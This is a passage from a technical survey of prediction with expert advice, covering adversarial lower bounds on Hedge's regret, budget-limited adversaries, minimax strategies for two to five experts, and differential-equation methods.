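A learner that knows T gains nothing against this adversary from a learning rate that only decreases. Let η′ be the rate when the adversary switches from alternating to favouring one expert. The rate is at least η′ during the alternation, where a higher rate increases regret, and at most η′ during the final run, where a lower rate increases regret. Using η′ throughout would therefore give no more regret, so the lower bound for fixed rates also applies to this learner.

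A learner that doesn't know T does worse. Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, point out that Gravin and colleagues let the decreasing learning rate depend on T, so their lower bound can't show the extra regret from not knowing T. Fang and colleagues play the same game with two experts, the rate 2√(ln N / t) and a final run of √T ln T rounds. The regret approaches √(T ln 2), which matches the guarantee for that rate and is √2 times the figure for a known T. Changing the constant doesn't help, because with the rate c/√t the alternation adds about c√T/4 to the regret and the run adds about (ln 2)√T/c, and the sum is smallest at c = 2√(ln 2), the constant already used.

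This extra factor of √2 comes from the form of the rate and can be avoided without knowing the horizon. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) describes a recent algorithm by Cai and colleagues that needs no horizon and whose regret approaches √(t ln N / 2) at every time t as the number of experts grows.

If the rate may rise as well as fall, the simple adversary fails. A learner that knows when the switch will come can set η to 0 during the alternation, which adds no regret, and to a huge value during the run, which adds about ½. The adversary therefore has to hide the switch, and Gravin and colleagues do this by drawing its time uniformly at random from the whole game. After the switch, the adversary lets one expert win for T^(3/4) rounds, then gives all experts equal losses until the end.

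The adversary also leaves the first round idle with probability ½. During the alternation, the learning rate η matters only in rounds where one team is ahead, because at a tie the learner splits its stake evenly whatever η is. Without the idle round, these would be the even rounds, and the learner could set η to 0 in only those rounds.

Now take a round after a fraction x of the game, and let η be the rate that the learner uses in it. The adversary is still alternating with probability 1 − x, which costs η/8 on average. It switches at about this point with probability 1/T, which costs (ln N)/η. The expected cost linked to this round's rate is therefore

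(1 − x)η/8 + (ln N)/(Tη) ≥ √((1 − x) ln N / (2T)),

because a + b is never less than 2√(ab). The right side no longer contains η, so no schedule can avoid it. Nor can a learner that draws its rates at random, since the inequality holds for every value it might draw. Summing over the rounds multiplies √(T ln N / 2) by the integral of √(1 − x) from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. For odd N the factor √(1 − 1/N²) appears again.

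The bound is weakest near the end of the game, when the adversary has almost certainly switched already and the learner can safely use a high learning rate. Gravin and colleagues therefore let the adversary alternate until the end with some probability, which raises the factor from 2/3 to 0.68. In the calculation above, the best probability is about 13%.

They also expected a non-uniform switching time to do better, and it does. If the adversary is still alternating after a fraction x of the game with probability √(1 − x), the same inequality implies that every round has the same minimum contribution to regret, and the factor becomes 1/√2, or about 0.71. The learner's best response to this adversary is to use the learning rate 2√(ln N / (T − t)), which rises throughout the game. With this rate, the learner's regret is about √(T ln N)/2 against any adversary that alternates and then favours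 one expert, whenever the switch comes.

This gives some support to Gravin and colleagues' remark that a learner might do better with higher rates towards the end. But the rising rate has a weakness when there are more than two experts. An adversary can begin by penalising all but two of them while the rate is still low, then alternate between those two until the game ends. With ten experts, this forces a regret of about 1.29√T, while the best fixed rate guarantees a regret of at most 1.07√T.

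Later work on the best possible algorithm has produced stronger lower bounds than most of these. Calder and Drenska's results imply that every algorithm, including Hedge with any learning rate, has a worst-case regret of at least 72%, 75% and 77% of √(T ln N / 2) with three, four and five experts respectively. For six or more, the lower bound in *New Potential-Based Bounds for the Geometric-Stopping Version of Prediction with Expert Advice* (Kobzar, Kohn and Wang, 2019) implies at least 73%. The bounds for varying rates still add something only with two experts, where the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve is 0.399√T. The uniform switching time gives a lower bound of 0.392√T for Hedge, and the refined version gives 0.40√T. The non-uniform switching time gives 0.416√T, so Hedge with a rate that depends only on time can't quite match the best algorithm for two experts.

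### Games that stop at random

Gravin and colleagues also study a game that ends with probability δ after each round, so it lasts 1/δ rounds on average. The expected number of remaining rounds stays the same as long as the game continues, so the learner has no reason to change its learning rate over time.

The order of the adversary's phases reverses for the same reason. If alternating is its best move at a tie, then after two rounds it is back at the tie with the same prospects, so alternating is still best and it never starts to favour one expert. An adversary that uses both phases must therefore favour one expert first, up to some gap, and then alternate around that gap until the game stops. This order also lets it collect the large early gains from favouring one expert while the game is almost certain to be still going.

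The cost is easiest to write in terms of q, the learner's share on the leading expert when the run ends. With two experts the run costs ln(2q)/η. Each later pair of rounds costs ηq(1 − q), and there are about 1/(2δ) pairs to come, so the regret is about

ln(2q)/η + ηq(1 − q)/(2δ).

The adversary picks q to maximise this, and the learner picks η to minimise that maximum. This gives η ≈ 2.20√δ, q ≈ 0.77 and a regret of 0.391/√δ, the exact value that Gravin and colleagues prove for small δ. Each phase contributes half of the regret. At the same η, the regret would be only 0.315/√δ if the adversary favoured one expert for ever, and 0.275/√δ if it alternated at the tie for ever.

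In a game that lasts 10,000 rounds on average, expert B wins about the first 55 rounds, the two experts then take turns winning, and the learner's regret is about 39.

*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that the best regret any algorithm can guarantee in this game with two experts is 1/(2√(2δ)), or 0.354/√δ. Hedge's regret is 10.6% above that optimum. In a game of known length, Hedge's regret with the best fixed rate is 48% above the optimum for that game.

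With N experts, the exact worst-case regret of Hedge is unknown. Gravin and colleagues prove a lower bound by considering each phase separately. If one expert wins for ever, the regret is (ln N)/η, and if two teams of experts alternate for ever, it is η/(8δ). The product of these two regrets is (ln N)/(8δ) whatever η is, so the larger is at least √(ln N / (8δ)). The upper bound, √(ln N / (2δ)), is twice this lower bound.

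Using both phases closes much of that gap. The adversary first favours one expert until that expert holds half the learner's weight, which adds ln(N/2)/η to the regret. It then alternates between penalising this expert and penalising all the others, which adds η/(8δ). The sum is at least √(ln(N/2) / (2δ)) for every fixed η. For ten experts this lower bound is 0.90/√δ, compared with 0.54/√δ from a single phase and an upper bound of 1.07/√δ. For a million experts it is 97% of the upper bound.

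Kobzar and colleagues gave what appear to be the first explicit lower bounds for the randomly stopped game that hold for every algorithm and any number of experts. Their bound for ten experts is 0.72/√δ. Calder and Drenska have since shown that with many experts the best possible regret is about √(π ln N / (8δ)), which is 89% of Hedge's upper bound. So with a very large number of experts, no algorithm can improve on Hedge with a well-tuned fixed learning rate by more than about 11%.

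## Limited penalties: how much an adversary can make Hedge lose

The adversaries described so far maximise regret, but an adversary could instead try to maximise the learner's cumulative loss. Without a limit on the penalties this is trivial, because the adversary can give every option a loss of 1 in every round. Every learner then has a cumulative loss of T and zero regret.

Anagnostou and Lambrou (2018), in *Playing with and against Hedge*, make the problem harder by limiting the adversary's penalties to a total of at most 1 per round. The adversary can put the whole penalty on one option or divide it among several. It knows that the learner uses Hedge, as well as β, the starting weights and the number of rounds. It must find the sequence of penalties that maximizes Hedge's total loss.

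Anagnostou and Lambrou suggest uses in computer networks, such as choosing a path for traffic or spreading a load. They also mention network interdiction and border control, where the adversary is a real opponent with limited means.

The budget also gives a benchmark, the loss of a learner that always splits its stake evenly. This learner loses 1/N of the penalties in each round, so it loses exactly T/N if the adversary uses its whole budget. No learner can guarantee a smaller loss, because the adversary can give every option a penalty of 1/N in every round. Anagnostou and Lambrou point out that paying the learner 1/N per round would make the game fair, since an even split would then break even. The question is how much more the adversary can make Hedge lose than an even split would.

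### Working backwards from the last round

Hedge's next bet depends only on its current bet and the current penalties. The adversary can therefore solve the game one round at a time. Let M_T(p) be the largest total loss it can cause in T rounds when Hedge's first bet is p. Then

M_T(p) = max over ℓ of [p · ℓ + M_{T−1}(p′)], with M₀ = 0,

where p′ is the bet after Hedge's update. The adversary weighs the loss it can cause now against the position it leaves for the remaining rounds.

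With two options, A and B, the bet is a single number, the share on A. Anagnostou and Lambrou compute M₁ on a grid of 10,001 values of this share, then M₂ from M₁, and so on. Exact formulas are harder to get because M_T, as a function of the starting share, has sharp corners, and their number grows with T. In a 2015 paper they worked out the formulas for games of up to three rounds. The recursion also shows that the adversary's best first move depends on the length of the game, so it has to know T before it starts.

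### Penalising the heaviest option

If the adversary must spend its whole budget on one option in each round, its best plan is the greedy one of always penalising the option with the largest share of the bet. Anagnostou and Lambrou proved this in 2014, and the 2018 paper outlines the argument for two options.

If the learner has more than half of its stake on A, the adversary does better to penalise A until the shares are nearly even, and the learner loses more than ½ each time. A less greedy adversary could penalise B first, causing a smaller loss now so that penalising A in the next round causes a larger one. But as in Gravin and colleagues' game, such back-and-forth moves hurt the learner most when the shares are nearly even.

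Near an even split, the greedy adversary rotates through the options. With two options, penalising A pushes its share below B's, so the adversary penalises B next, and then A again. With N options, it penalises each in turn in a fixed order. After N rounds, every option has had the same total penalty, so Hedge has multiplied all the weights by the same factor and returns to its earlier bet. The cycle then repeats with the same losses, and Hedge's weights never concentrate on one option.

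### What a rotation costs

Let w be the share on A just before the adversary penalises it. Over a cycle of two rounds, the learner loses

w + (1 − w)/(wβ + 1 − w).

This is largest when w = 1/(1 + √β). The learner then has a share of 1/(1 + √β) on whichever option the adversary is about to penalise, and loses that amount in every round. A learner that reacts more strongly to penalties (smaller β) loses more to a rotation. The loss per round is 0.513 for β = 0.9, 0.586 for β = 0.5 and 0.760 for β = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

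For N options, Anagnostou and Lambrou give the cost of the best cycle as

N(1 − β^(1/N)) / (1 − β).

They call this a straightforward generalisation and give no proof, but it can be proved by tracking the total weight. When the adversary gives a single option a penalty of 1, the learner's loss in that round is (1 − r)/(1 − β), where r is the fraction of the total weight that remains afterwards. Over a full cycle, every weight is multiplied by β, so the product of the N fractions is β. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The loss over the cycle is therefore largest when every r equals β^(1/N), which gives the formula.

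With β = 0.8, the adversary's best cycle makes Hedge lose 1.056 with two options and 1.103 with ten, while each option loses 1. As N grows, Hedge's loss per cycle approaches ln(1/β)/(1 − β), or 1.116, which is the constant c in Freund and Schapire's guarantee L ≤ cL* + a ln N. Rotating the loss among many options therefore makes Hedge lose almost c times as much as the best option, which is enough to show that c cannot be lowered.

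A similar argument bounds how much any adversary that keeps to the budget can make Hedge lose, whether or not it uses fractional penalties, provided Hedge starts with equal weights.

1. In each round, let r be the fraction of the total weight that remains. The straight-line inequality from the 1997 proof says that the learner's loss is at most (1 − r)/(1 − β).
2. The product of these fractions over the whole game is the final total weight, which is the average of β^(Lᵢ) over the options.
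3. The losses Lᵢ sum to at most T. Since β^x is a convex function of x, the average in step 2 is at least β^(T/N).
4. The sum of the T fractions is therefore at least Tβ^(1/N), which gives

L ≤ T(1 − β^(1/N)) / (1 − β).

This ceiling equals Hedge's loss when the adversary repeats the best rotation for the whole game. With two options it is T/(1 + √β). The ceiling applies to all sequences of penalties, and it is lower than the limit of T/(βN) that Anagnostou and Lambrou prove for rotations over whole cycles.

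### A fractional first penalty

A greedy adversary inflicts slightly less loss than the best rotation on a learner that starts with an even split. When it alternates from a tie, the learner loses ½ + 1/(1 + β) per pair of rounds, compared with 2/(1 + √β) under the best rotation. The leading option's share grows more and more slowly as its lead increases, so the learner loses more in two rounds with a lead of half a penalty than in one round at a tie and one with a lead of a full penalty.

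The adversary can create the half-penalty lead without reducing the learner's loss, because when the shares are even, the learner loses ½ however the adversary divides its budget. A first penalty of ¾ on A and ¼ on B leaves B half a penalty ahead, with a share of 1/(1 + √β). The adversary then penalises B, A, B and so on.

In a three-round game, Anagnostou and Lambrou show that this is the best plan. The penalties on A and B are (¾, ¼), then (0, 1), then (1, 0), and the total loss is

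½ + 2/(1 + √β).

The learner loses a total of 1 + 1/(1 + β) against the greedy plan. With β = 0.1, this is 1.91, compared with 2.02 against the best plan. With β = 0.8, the two totals agree to three decimal places, at 1.556. In a two-round game, the adversary does best to penalise one option and then the other. A fractional first penalty does not help, because only one round is left to use the lead.

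The fractional opening increases the learner's loss but reduces its regret. With β = 0.8, regret after three rounds is 0.56 under the greedy plan and 0.31 under the plan that maximizes the learner's total loss. Regret is lower under the second plan because the best option loses 1.25 instead of 1.

For longer games that start from an even split, Anagnostou and Lambrou find that the same opening is best when T is odd. The largest total loss is then

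½ + (T − 1)/(1 + √β).

When T is even, the rounds after the first do not divide into complete pairs. One of the two options takes an extra penalty, so the adversary prefers a larger share on that option, even at the expense of the other. If it opens with a penalty of x on A and 1 − x on B, the learner's total loss over T = 2k rounds is

½ + k/(1 + β^(2x−1)) + (k − 1)/(1 + β^(2−2x)).

The best x lies between ¾ and 1, and satisfies

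β^(2x) = [(1 − β)√(β³k(k − 1)) − β²] / [k(1 − β) + β]

unless this would make x larger than 1, in which case x = 1 is best. (The formula Anagnostou and Lambrou print for x lacks a factor of ½, but their graph of the best x is consistent with the corrected version.) The purely greedy plan is exactly optimal for even T up to 2((1 + β)/(1 − β))². For β = 0.6, this limit is 32 rounds, as they also found numerically. For β = 0.8 it is 162, and for β = 0.9 it is 722. In longer games the best x falls towards ¾.

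### Ten rounds with unequal starting weights

A learner that starts with unequal weights gives the adversary an extra opportunity to increase its loss. Anagnostou and Lambrou work through a ten-round game with β = 0.8, where an even split would lose 5.

| Starting share on A | Best penalties on A | Hedge's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5.278 |
| 0.62 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5.409 |
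| 0.883 | 0.797, then 1 in every round | 7.173 |

The game has two phases. In the first, called the transitional phase, the adversary keeps penalising A while the learner slowly moves its stake to B. In the second, the adversary rotates which expert it penalises. The first phase lasts the whole game if A's starting share of the stake is close to 1, and is skipped if that share is ½.

With a starting share of 0.62, the greedy plan leads to a rotation that is slightly worse for the learner than an even split, but not the worst possible. Reducing the first penalty from 1 to 0.847 would lead to the worst rotation after three rounds. However, the adversary would give up 0.037 in the first round and raise the learner's loss during the rotation by only 0.00003 per round. Over ten rounds, the total is 5.389 with the smaller first penalty and 5.409 without it.

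Anagnostou and Lambrou estimate that the adjustment needs more than a thousand rounds to beat the greedy plan, but they count only the loss in the first round. The smaller first penalty also leaves the learner with more weight on A in the second and third rounds, which recovers all but 0.003 of that loss. The full adjustment therefore beats the greedy plan after about 100 rounds if T is odd. If T is even, the greedy plan gets one extra round with the larger of its two rotating shares, so the full adjustment needs about 620 rounds.

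If the adversary uses a partial penalty, it should do so early. The learner loses 1.6940 over three rounds when a penalty of 0.847 comes before two full penalties, and 1.6937 when it comes after them. The learner ends with the same bet in either order, but the early partial penalty leaves a larger share on A for the full penalties that follow.

A starting share of 0.883 for A is a borderline case. Ten full penalties on A bring its share down to 0.503 before the last round, so the adversary never has a reason to switch to B. A slightly smaller first penalty still increases the learner's total loss. The learner loses 0.727 instead of 0.883 in the first round, but between 0.01 and 0.023 more in every later round. Its total loss passes that under full penalties only in the tenth round, and ends 0.003 higher. If A's starting share is above 0.903, the adversary does best with full penalties on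 A throughout.

### What is proved

Anagnostou and Lambrou describe their work as a full solution apart from minor details, but it combines proofs, omitted proofs and numerical tests.

| Result | Support |
|---|---|
| Rotating penalties make Hedge's bets and losses repeat every N rounds | Proof in the 2018 paper |
| Greedy play is best among all-or-nothing penalties | Proof in the 2014 paper, outline in the 2018 paper |
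| Full penalties on A are best if its share would still exceed ½ after the last round | Statement that induction works, no proof |
| A smaller first penalty is best if A's share would fall below ½ only after the last round | No proof |
| An adjustment should come as early as possible | Statement that induction works, no proof |
| Two rules for reaching a target share near ½ within two rounds | One-sentence argument |
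| The formula for equal starting weights | Exact for up to three rounds, numerical tests for longer games |

The fourth result is not quite right as stated. It calls for a first penalty below 1 for every starting share in a range that, for β = 0.8 and ten rounds, runs from 0.882 to 0.903. The paper's own calculations show that a full first penalty is best in the upper part of that range. The tests also suggest that the adversary should never reduce the first penalty by more than about ¼ in these borderline games.

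Together, these results show that the adversary's best sequence has at most one fractional penalty, either at the start of the game or when the rotation begins, and that every other penalty goes entirely to one option. The adversary therefore only has to try the few possible patterns and optimise the fractional penalty in each.

Anagnostou and Lambrou also estimate how much an adversary loses by playing greedily throughout. During a rotation, the shortfall is at most

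½ · [2/(1 + √β) − ½ − 1/(1 + β)]

per round. This approaches ¼ when β is near 0, but it is about 0.0025 for β = 0.5 and less than 0.0001 for β = 0.8. Before the rotation, they put the total shortfall at less than ½, and usually at around a thousandth. The limit of ½ depends on the numerical finding about the size of the first adjustment. They conclude that the greedy plan is good enough in practice unless the game lasts thousands of rounds.

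For equal starting weights, the upper bound of T/(1 + √β) on Hedge's loss supports this conclusion without the unproved lemmas. When T is odd, the plan that opens with (¾, ¼) falls short of the bound by 1/(1 + √β) − ½, which is 0.028 for β = 0.8. A better plan, if one exists, can therefore increase the loss by at most that amount for any odd T.

### From a regret bound to a limit on total loss

Under the penalty budget, the options' cumulative losses sum to at most T, so the best of the N options loses at most T/N. Hedge's total loss is therefore at most T/N plus its regret bound.

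With two options, equal starting weights, β = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds, an adversary that alternates penalties between the options makes Hedge lose about 513.2. An even split would lose 500 if the adversary spent its whole budget.

| Argument | Hedge loses at most |
|---|---|
| Total weight and the penalty budget | 513.2 |
| Hoeffding form of the regret bound | 519.8 |
| 1997 form of the regret bound | 533.7 |

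The first limit is less than 0.01 above what the greedy adversary achieves. The other two are looser because a regret bound has to cover adversaries with other aims. The Hoeffding form, for example, allows 13.2 for regret from reacting and 6.6 for regret from not knowing which option is best. A rotation causes almost exactly the first amount and none of the second, because no single option ever becomes the best.

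The difference is greater with ten options. For the same β and T, an even split loses 100, and the greedy rotation makes Hedge lose 104.8, which matches the ceiling to two decimal places. The 1997 form of the bound allows a loss of 128, and the Hoeffding form allows 135. The term for finding the best of ten experts accounts for 23 and 22 of these totals, respectively, and an adversary that treats all ten options equally cannot make Hedge lose that amount.

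In return for this risk, Hedge can lose far less than an even split. If the adversary penalises A in every round, an even split loses 500, while Hedge loses 6.8. Against an adversary that uses its whole budget, Hedge can lose at most 13.2 more than an even split and as much as 493 less. A β closer to 1 would reduce the possible extra loss but make Hedge slower to find a good option.

### Maximising loss and maximising regret

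An adversary should rotate the penalty between options until the end to cause a large loss, but stop rotating early and favour one option to cause a large regret, as in the two-phase game that Gravin and colleagues built. With two options, both plans stay within the budget because each round penalises exactly one option. The table compares the plans for β = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds.

| Adversary's plan | Hedge's loss | Best option's loss | Regret |
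|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate for all 1,000 rounds | 513.2 | 500 | 13.2 |
| Alternate for 960 rounds, then favour B for 40 | 499.3 | 480 | 19.3 |
| Alternate for 900 rounds, then favour B for 100 | 468.7 | 450 | 18.7 |
| Favour B for all 1,000 rounds | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |

Under the plan that favours B for the last 100 rounds, the learner loses 6.8 in those rounds. It would have lost 51.3 if the adversary had kept alternating, so its total loss falls by about 44.5. But B's loss in those rounds falls by more, from 50 to 0, so the learner's regret rises by about 5.5 even though it loses less.

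Shortening the final run to 40 rounds raises regret to 19.3, close to the Hoeffding limit of 19.8 for this learning rate. Beyond 40 rounds, each extra round of the run would add less to regret than a round of alternation. Although this plan causes the most regret, Hedge's total loss is 499.3, slightly less than the 500 it would have lost by ignoring the penalties and splitting evenly.

The right measure depends on the question. A border inspector who wants to stop as much traffic as possible would maximise total loss, while a theorist who wants to know how good an algorithm is would maximise regret.

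The budget matters more to the regret-maximising adversary when there are more than two options. With ten options, Gravin and colleagues' adversary needs a budget of 5 per round while it alternates and 9 in the final run. An adversary with a budget of 1 cannot assign most of those penalties, so the maximum regret it can cause is much smaller.

### An adversary that may hit only one expert

Luo and Schapire (2013), in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*, look for the learner with the smallest worst-case regret, instead of fixing the learner and looking for the largest loss. In each round of their game, the adversary gives one expert a loss of 1 and the others a loss of 0. These penalties are all-or-nothing, as in the greedy plan above.

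If the adversary chose its target uniformly at random in every round, every learner would have the same expected regret, as with the coin flips. Here that regret is T/N minus the expected loss of the luckiest expert. Luo and Schapire prove that this is also the minimax regret, so an adversary that plans its penalties can do no better against the best learner than one that picks targets at random.

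The proof has the same structure as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' solution of the forecasting game. Let V(M, r) be the expected final regret from the remaining rounds under random penalties, when the experts' losses so far are M and r rounds remain. It equals r/N minus the expected final loss of the best expert. The learner gives expert i the share

pᵢ = V(M, r) − V(M + eᵢ, r − 1),

where M + eᵢ is the list of losses after expert i takes one more penalty. If the adversary penalises expert i, the learner loses pᵢ, and the value of the remaining game falls by exactly pᵢ. The shares add up to 1 because V is an average over the N possible targets.

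These equalities hold whichever expert the adversary picks, so the learner's final regret is the same on every sequence of penalties. The learner's total loss is this fixed regret plus the loss of the best expert. An adversary can therefore maximise the total by spreading the penalties evenly, which makes the best expert lose as much as possible.

With two experts and 1,000 rounds, Luo and Schapire's learner has a fixed regret of about 12.6, so it loses about 512.6 if the adversary alternates between the experts and 12.6 if the adversary always penalises the same one. Hedge with β = 0.9 loses 513.2 and 6.8 in those cases, but its regret can reach 19.3, while the other learner's never exceeds 12.6.

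Luo and Schapire also bound the minimax regret by

(√T/N) · √(2(N − 1) ln N).

The factor in front of √T is 0.59 for two experts, peaks at 0.72 for four, and then falls to 0.64 for ten and 0.30 for a hundred. In the ordinary game, by contrast, minimax regret grows with the number of experts. Adding experts increases the luckiest one's lead over the average, measured in standard deviations, roughly as √(ln N). But here the experts share a fixed number of penalties. Each receives about T/N of them, with a standard deviation of roughly √(T/N), which shrinks faster than √(ln N) grows.

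For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 20.4. The minimax regret is about 15, by a normal approximation to the number of penalties each expert takes. An adversary that flips a separate coin for every expert forces a regret of about 24, but it penalises five experts per round on average, while Luo and Schapire allow only one.

Their learner uses V, which takes exponential time to compute exactly, so Luo and Schapire suggest estimating it by simulating random penalties for the remaining rounds. The learner also uses the number of rounds remaining, but it doesn't need the exact number if the length of the game is random and both players know its distribution. Luo and Schapire prove that the best expected regret is then the same as if both players had known the actual length in advance. In each round, the learner averages the bets it would make for every length that is still possible,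 weighting each bet by the probability of that length.

That result depends on the restriction to one penalty per round, and Luo and Schapire give a counterexample for more general losses. Even when the learner's expected regret is the smallest possible, its regret can be large in a game of unfavourable length. This can happen when the length has, for example, a uniform distribution over a very long range, because the averaged bets are then close to an even split and the learner hardly reacts to the penalties.

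## Where another algorithm does better than Hedge

Other algorithms can guarantee much less regret than Hedge when there are only a few experts, but not when there are very many. For two experts and 1,000 rounds, Hedge with the best fixed learning rate guarantees a regret of at most 18.6, while another algorithm guarantees at most 12.6.

The minimax regret of that game is 12.6, which means that no algorithm can guarantee less. Each learner has a largest regret that an adversary can cause it, and the minimax regret is the smallest of these.

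### Two experts and a random walk

Thomas Cover solved the game for two experts in a paper he presented in 1965. The adversary gains nothing by giving both experts the same loss, so in each round one expert loses 1 and the other loses 0. The learner only needs to know the number of rounds left and the gap between the experts' cumulative losses. Let p be the share of its stake on the trailing expert. As in the game against Hedge, widening the gap by 1 adds p to the regret, and narrowing it by 1 subtracts p. At a tie the learner splits its stake evenly, and the regret rises by ½ whichever expert loses.

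Let V(r, g) be the regret still to come when r rounds remain, the gap is g and both sides play as well as possible. The learner picks p so that the adversary's two moves are equally good:

p + V(r − 1, g + 1) = −p + V(r − 1, g − 1).

V(r, g) is then the average of V(r − 1, g + 1) and V(r − 1, g − 1), as if a fair coin moved the gap up or down. Regret accumulates only at ties, so V(T, 0) is half the expected number of rounds that start with a tie when coin flips move the gap. The probability of a tie after 2k rounds is about 1/√(πk), and adding these up over the game gives

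minimax regret ≈ √(T/(2π)) ≈ 0.399√T.

The random walk also gives the optimal bet. Solving the equation for p shows that the learner's share on the trailing expert is the probability that this expert would finish ahead if coin flips decided all the rounds after the current one. A final tie counts as half.

In a three-round game, the learner starts with an even split. Suppose A loses the first round. Leaving out round 2, A can at best draw level in round 3, with probability ½, and the learner gives A half that probability as its share in round 2, which is ¼. If A loses again, it can no longer catch up and gets nothing in round 3. If B loses instead, the learner returns to an even split. The regret is ¾ whichever expert loses in each round. Hedge with β = 1/3 makes the same bets except after two losses for A, when it still puts a tenth of its stake on A. If A then loses a third time, Hedge's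 regret is 0.85.

In longer games, Hedge with a fixed rate, unlike the optimal learner, does not adjust its weights for the number of rounds left. With η = 0.0745, the best fixed rate for 1,000 rounds, it puts 32% of its weight on an expert that is 10 behind, at every stage. The optimal learner puts about 38% on that expert with 1,000 rounds left and about 16% with 100 left. Hedge therefore reacts too strongly early on, when a gap of 10 means little, and too weakly near the end.

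Cover's method fills in a table of about T² values before the game starts and handles only losses of 0 and 1. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* replaces the random walk with its continuous limit, Brownian motion. The resulting algorithm takes constant time per round, accepts any losses between 0 and 1, and has regret at most √(T/(2π)) + 1.3.

When the game instead stops with probability δ after each round, the optimal bet is even simpler. Gravin, Peres and Sivan show in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* that the learner should put a share ½ξᵈ of its bet on the expert that trails by d, where ξ is about 1 − √(2δ). Here ξᵈ is the probability that a coin-flip walk closes the gap before the game stops, and the factor of ½ reflects that each expert is then equally likely to finish ahead. They also prove that neither Hedge nor any mixture of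 Hedge algorithms with different learning rates can reproduce the optimal algorithm.

### Three and four experts

With more experts, the adversary has more ways to choose which ones lose. Gravin, Peres and Sivan prove that the adversary can restrict itself to balanced play, in which every expert has the same expected loss in each round. Against a balanced adversary all learners have the same expected loss, so the adversary only has to keep the best expert's loss low. While one expert leads alone, its expected loss per round equals the learner's, so the expected regret doesn't change. When several experts tie for the lead, the lowest cumulative loss rises only if all of them lose, so the expected regret grows. The adversary therefore tries to make ties for the lead as frequent as possible.

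With three experts, an optimal adversary tosses a coin in each round to decide whether the leader loses or the other two both lose. If the game stops with probability δ after each round, the minimax regret is about 0.471/√δ. If the number of rounds T is known in advance, the minimax regret is close to √(8T/(9π)), or about 0.532√T, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Gabillon (2017) found strategies that come close to it.

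For two and three experts, the optimal learner in the randomly stopped game gives each expert a weight equal to the probability that it would finish in the lead if the optimal adversary kept playing. A learner that must pick one expert can pick with these probabilities by simulating the rest of the game once and following the winner.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan looked for a rule of this kind for any number of experts. They solved small games by computer and found that with four or more experts, the exact optimal adversary depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as the experts' order. But a simple rule, the comb, seemed to do just as well in long games. The adversary ranks the experts by cumulative loss and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts all lose 1. With four experts, the comb forces a regret of about π/(4√(2δ)), or 0.555/√δ. They conjectured that the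 comb is optimal in long games for every number of experts.

Bayraktar, Ekren and Yili Zhang proved the conjecture for four experts in the randomly stopped game. Bayraktar, Ekren and Xin Zhang proved it for four experts and a known T, where the minimax regret is √(πT/8), about 0.627√T. Both proofs use a differential equation.

### How differential equations enter

Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn showed how to replace a long game with a partial differential equation (PDE), an equation relating a function's rates of change in several variables. Let xᵢ be the learner's regret so far against expert i, and let U be the final regret under best play by both sides, as a function of the xᵢ and the time left, τ. When τ = 0, U is the largest of the xᵢ.

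In one round, the adversary spares a group of experts and penalises the rest. Let vᵢ be 1 if it spares expert i and 0 otherwise. The learner's regret against expert i changes by vᵢ − p · v. Because one round is small compared with a long game, the change in U is approximately a first-order term plus a much smaller second-order term.

1. The first-order term is Σᵢ vᵢ(∂U/∂xᵢ − pᵢ). The learner makes it zero for every v by betting pᵢ = ∂U/∂xᵢ.
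2. The second-order term is half the curvature of U in the direction v. The adversary picks the v with the largest curvature, then tosses a coin to decide whether to spare that group or all the others.
3. The time left falls with each round, and the two effects must balance, since U already assumes best play.

The result is

∂U/∂τ = ½ maxᵥ (second derivative of U in the direction v).

Two experts can be usefully divided in only one way, and the formula becomes the one-dimensional heat equation. When the experts start tied, its solution is √(τ/(2π)), which is Cover's value. With more experts, heat spreads at each point only along the direction of greatest curvature, which may differ from point to point.

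Drenska and Kohn proved that the minimax regret of the real game, divided by √T, approaches the solution of this equation as T grows. To look for an optimal adversary, one can guess that a single division of the ranks, such as the comb's, is best everywhere. The maximum then disappears, and the equation becomes much easier to solve. One checks the guess by showing that no other division has a larger curvature in that solution.

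### Five or more experts

Chase gave the first evidence against the comb in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* (2019), which compared the regret caused by the comb and by another rank-based rule when there are five experts. Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir later solved the differential equation numerically for up to ten experts. Their results suggested that the comb is not the best rule with five or more experts, and that no fixed division of the ranks is best with six or more.

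In autumn 2026, Calder and Drenska (*An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*) and Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (*Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*) independently found and proved the same solution for the randomly stopped game. With five experts, the adversary should put the first- and third-ranked experts in one group and the second, fourth and fifth in the other. The comb would put the fifth expert with the first and third, and it matches the better rule only when the top two experts are tied and the next two are also tied. The minimax regret is 45π²/(512√(2δ)), or about 0.613/√δ.

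*The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) solves the game with a known number of rounds, T, where the minimax regret is about 0.692√T. Calder and Drenska verified their solution with computer-checked inequalities and the proof assistant Lean, while Bayraktar and colleagues verified theirs with a proof that a reader can check by hand.

These results don't quite settle the original conjecture, which concerns games that start with all experts tied. A tie among all five is one of the points where the comb matches the better rule. The game soon moves away from such points, but showing that the comb therefore produces noticeably less regret than the better rule requires a further argument about the real game. Calder and Drenska have announced a proof, in a separate paper, that the comb falls short for five or more experts.

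| Experts | Ranks that lose together | Minimax regret | Hedge's guarantee | Both for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 against 2 | 0.399√T | 0.589√T | 12.6 and 18.6 |
| 3 | 1 against 2 and 3 | 0.532√T | 0.741√T | 16.8 and 23.4 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 | 0.627√T | 0.833√T | 19.8 and 26.3 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 against 2, 4 and 5 | 0.692√T | 0.897√T | 21.9 and 28.4 |

Calder and Drenska proved in October 2026 that, with six or more experts, no fixed division of the ranks is optimal throughout the game. Their proof rules out the possible divisions in three steps.

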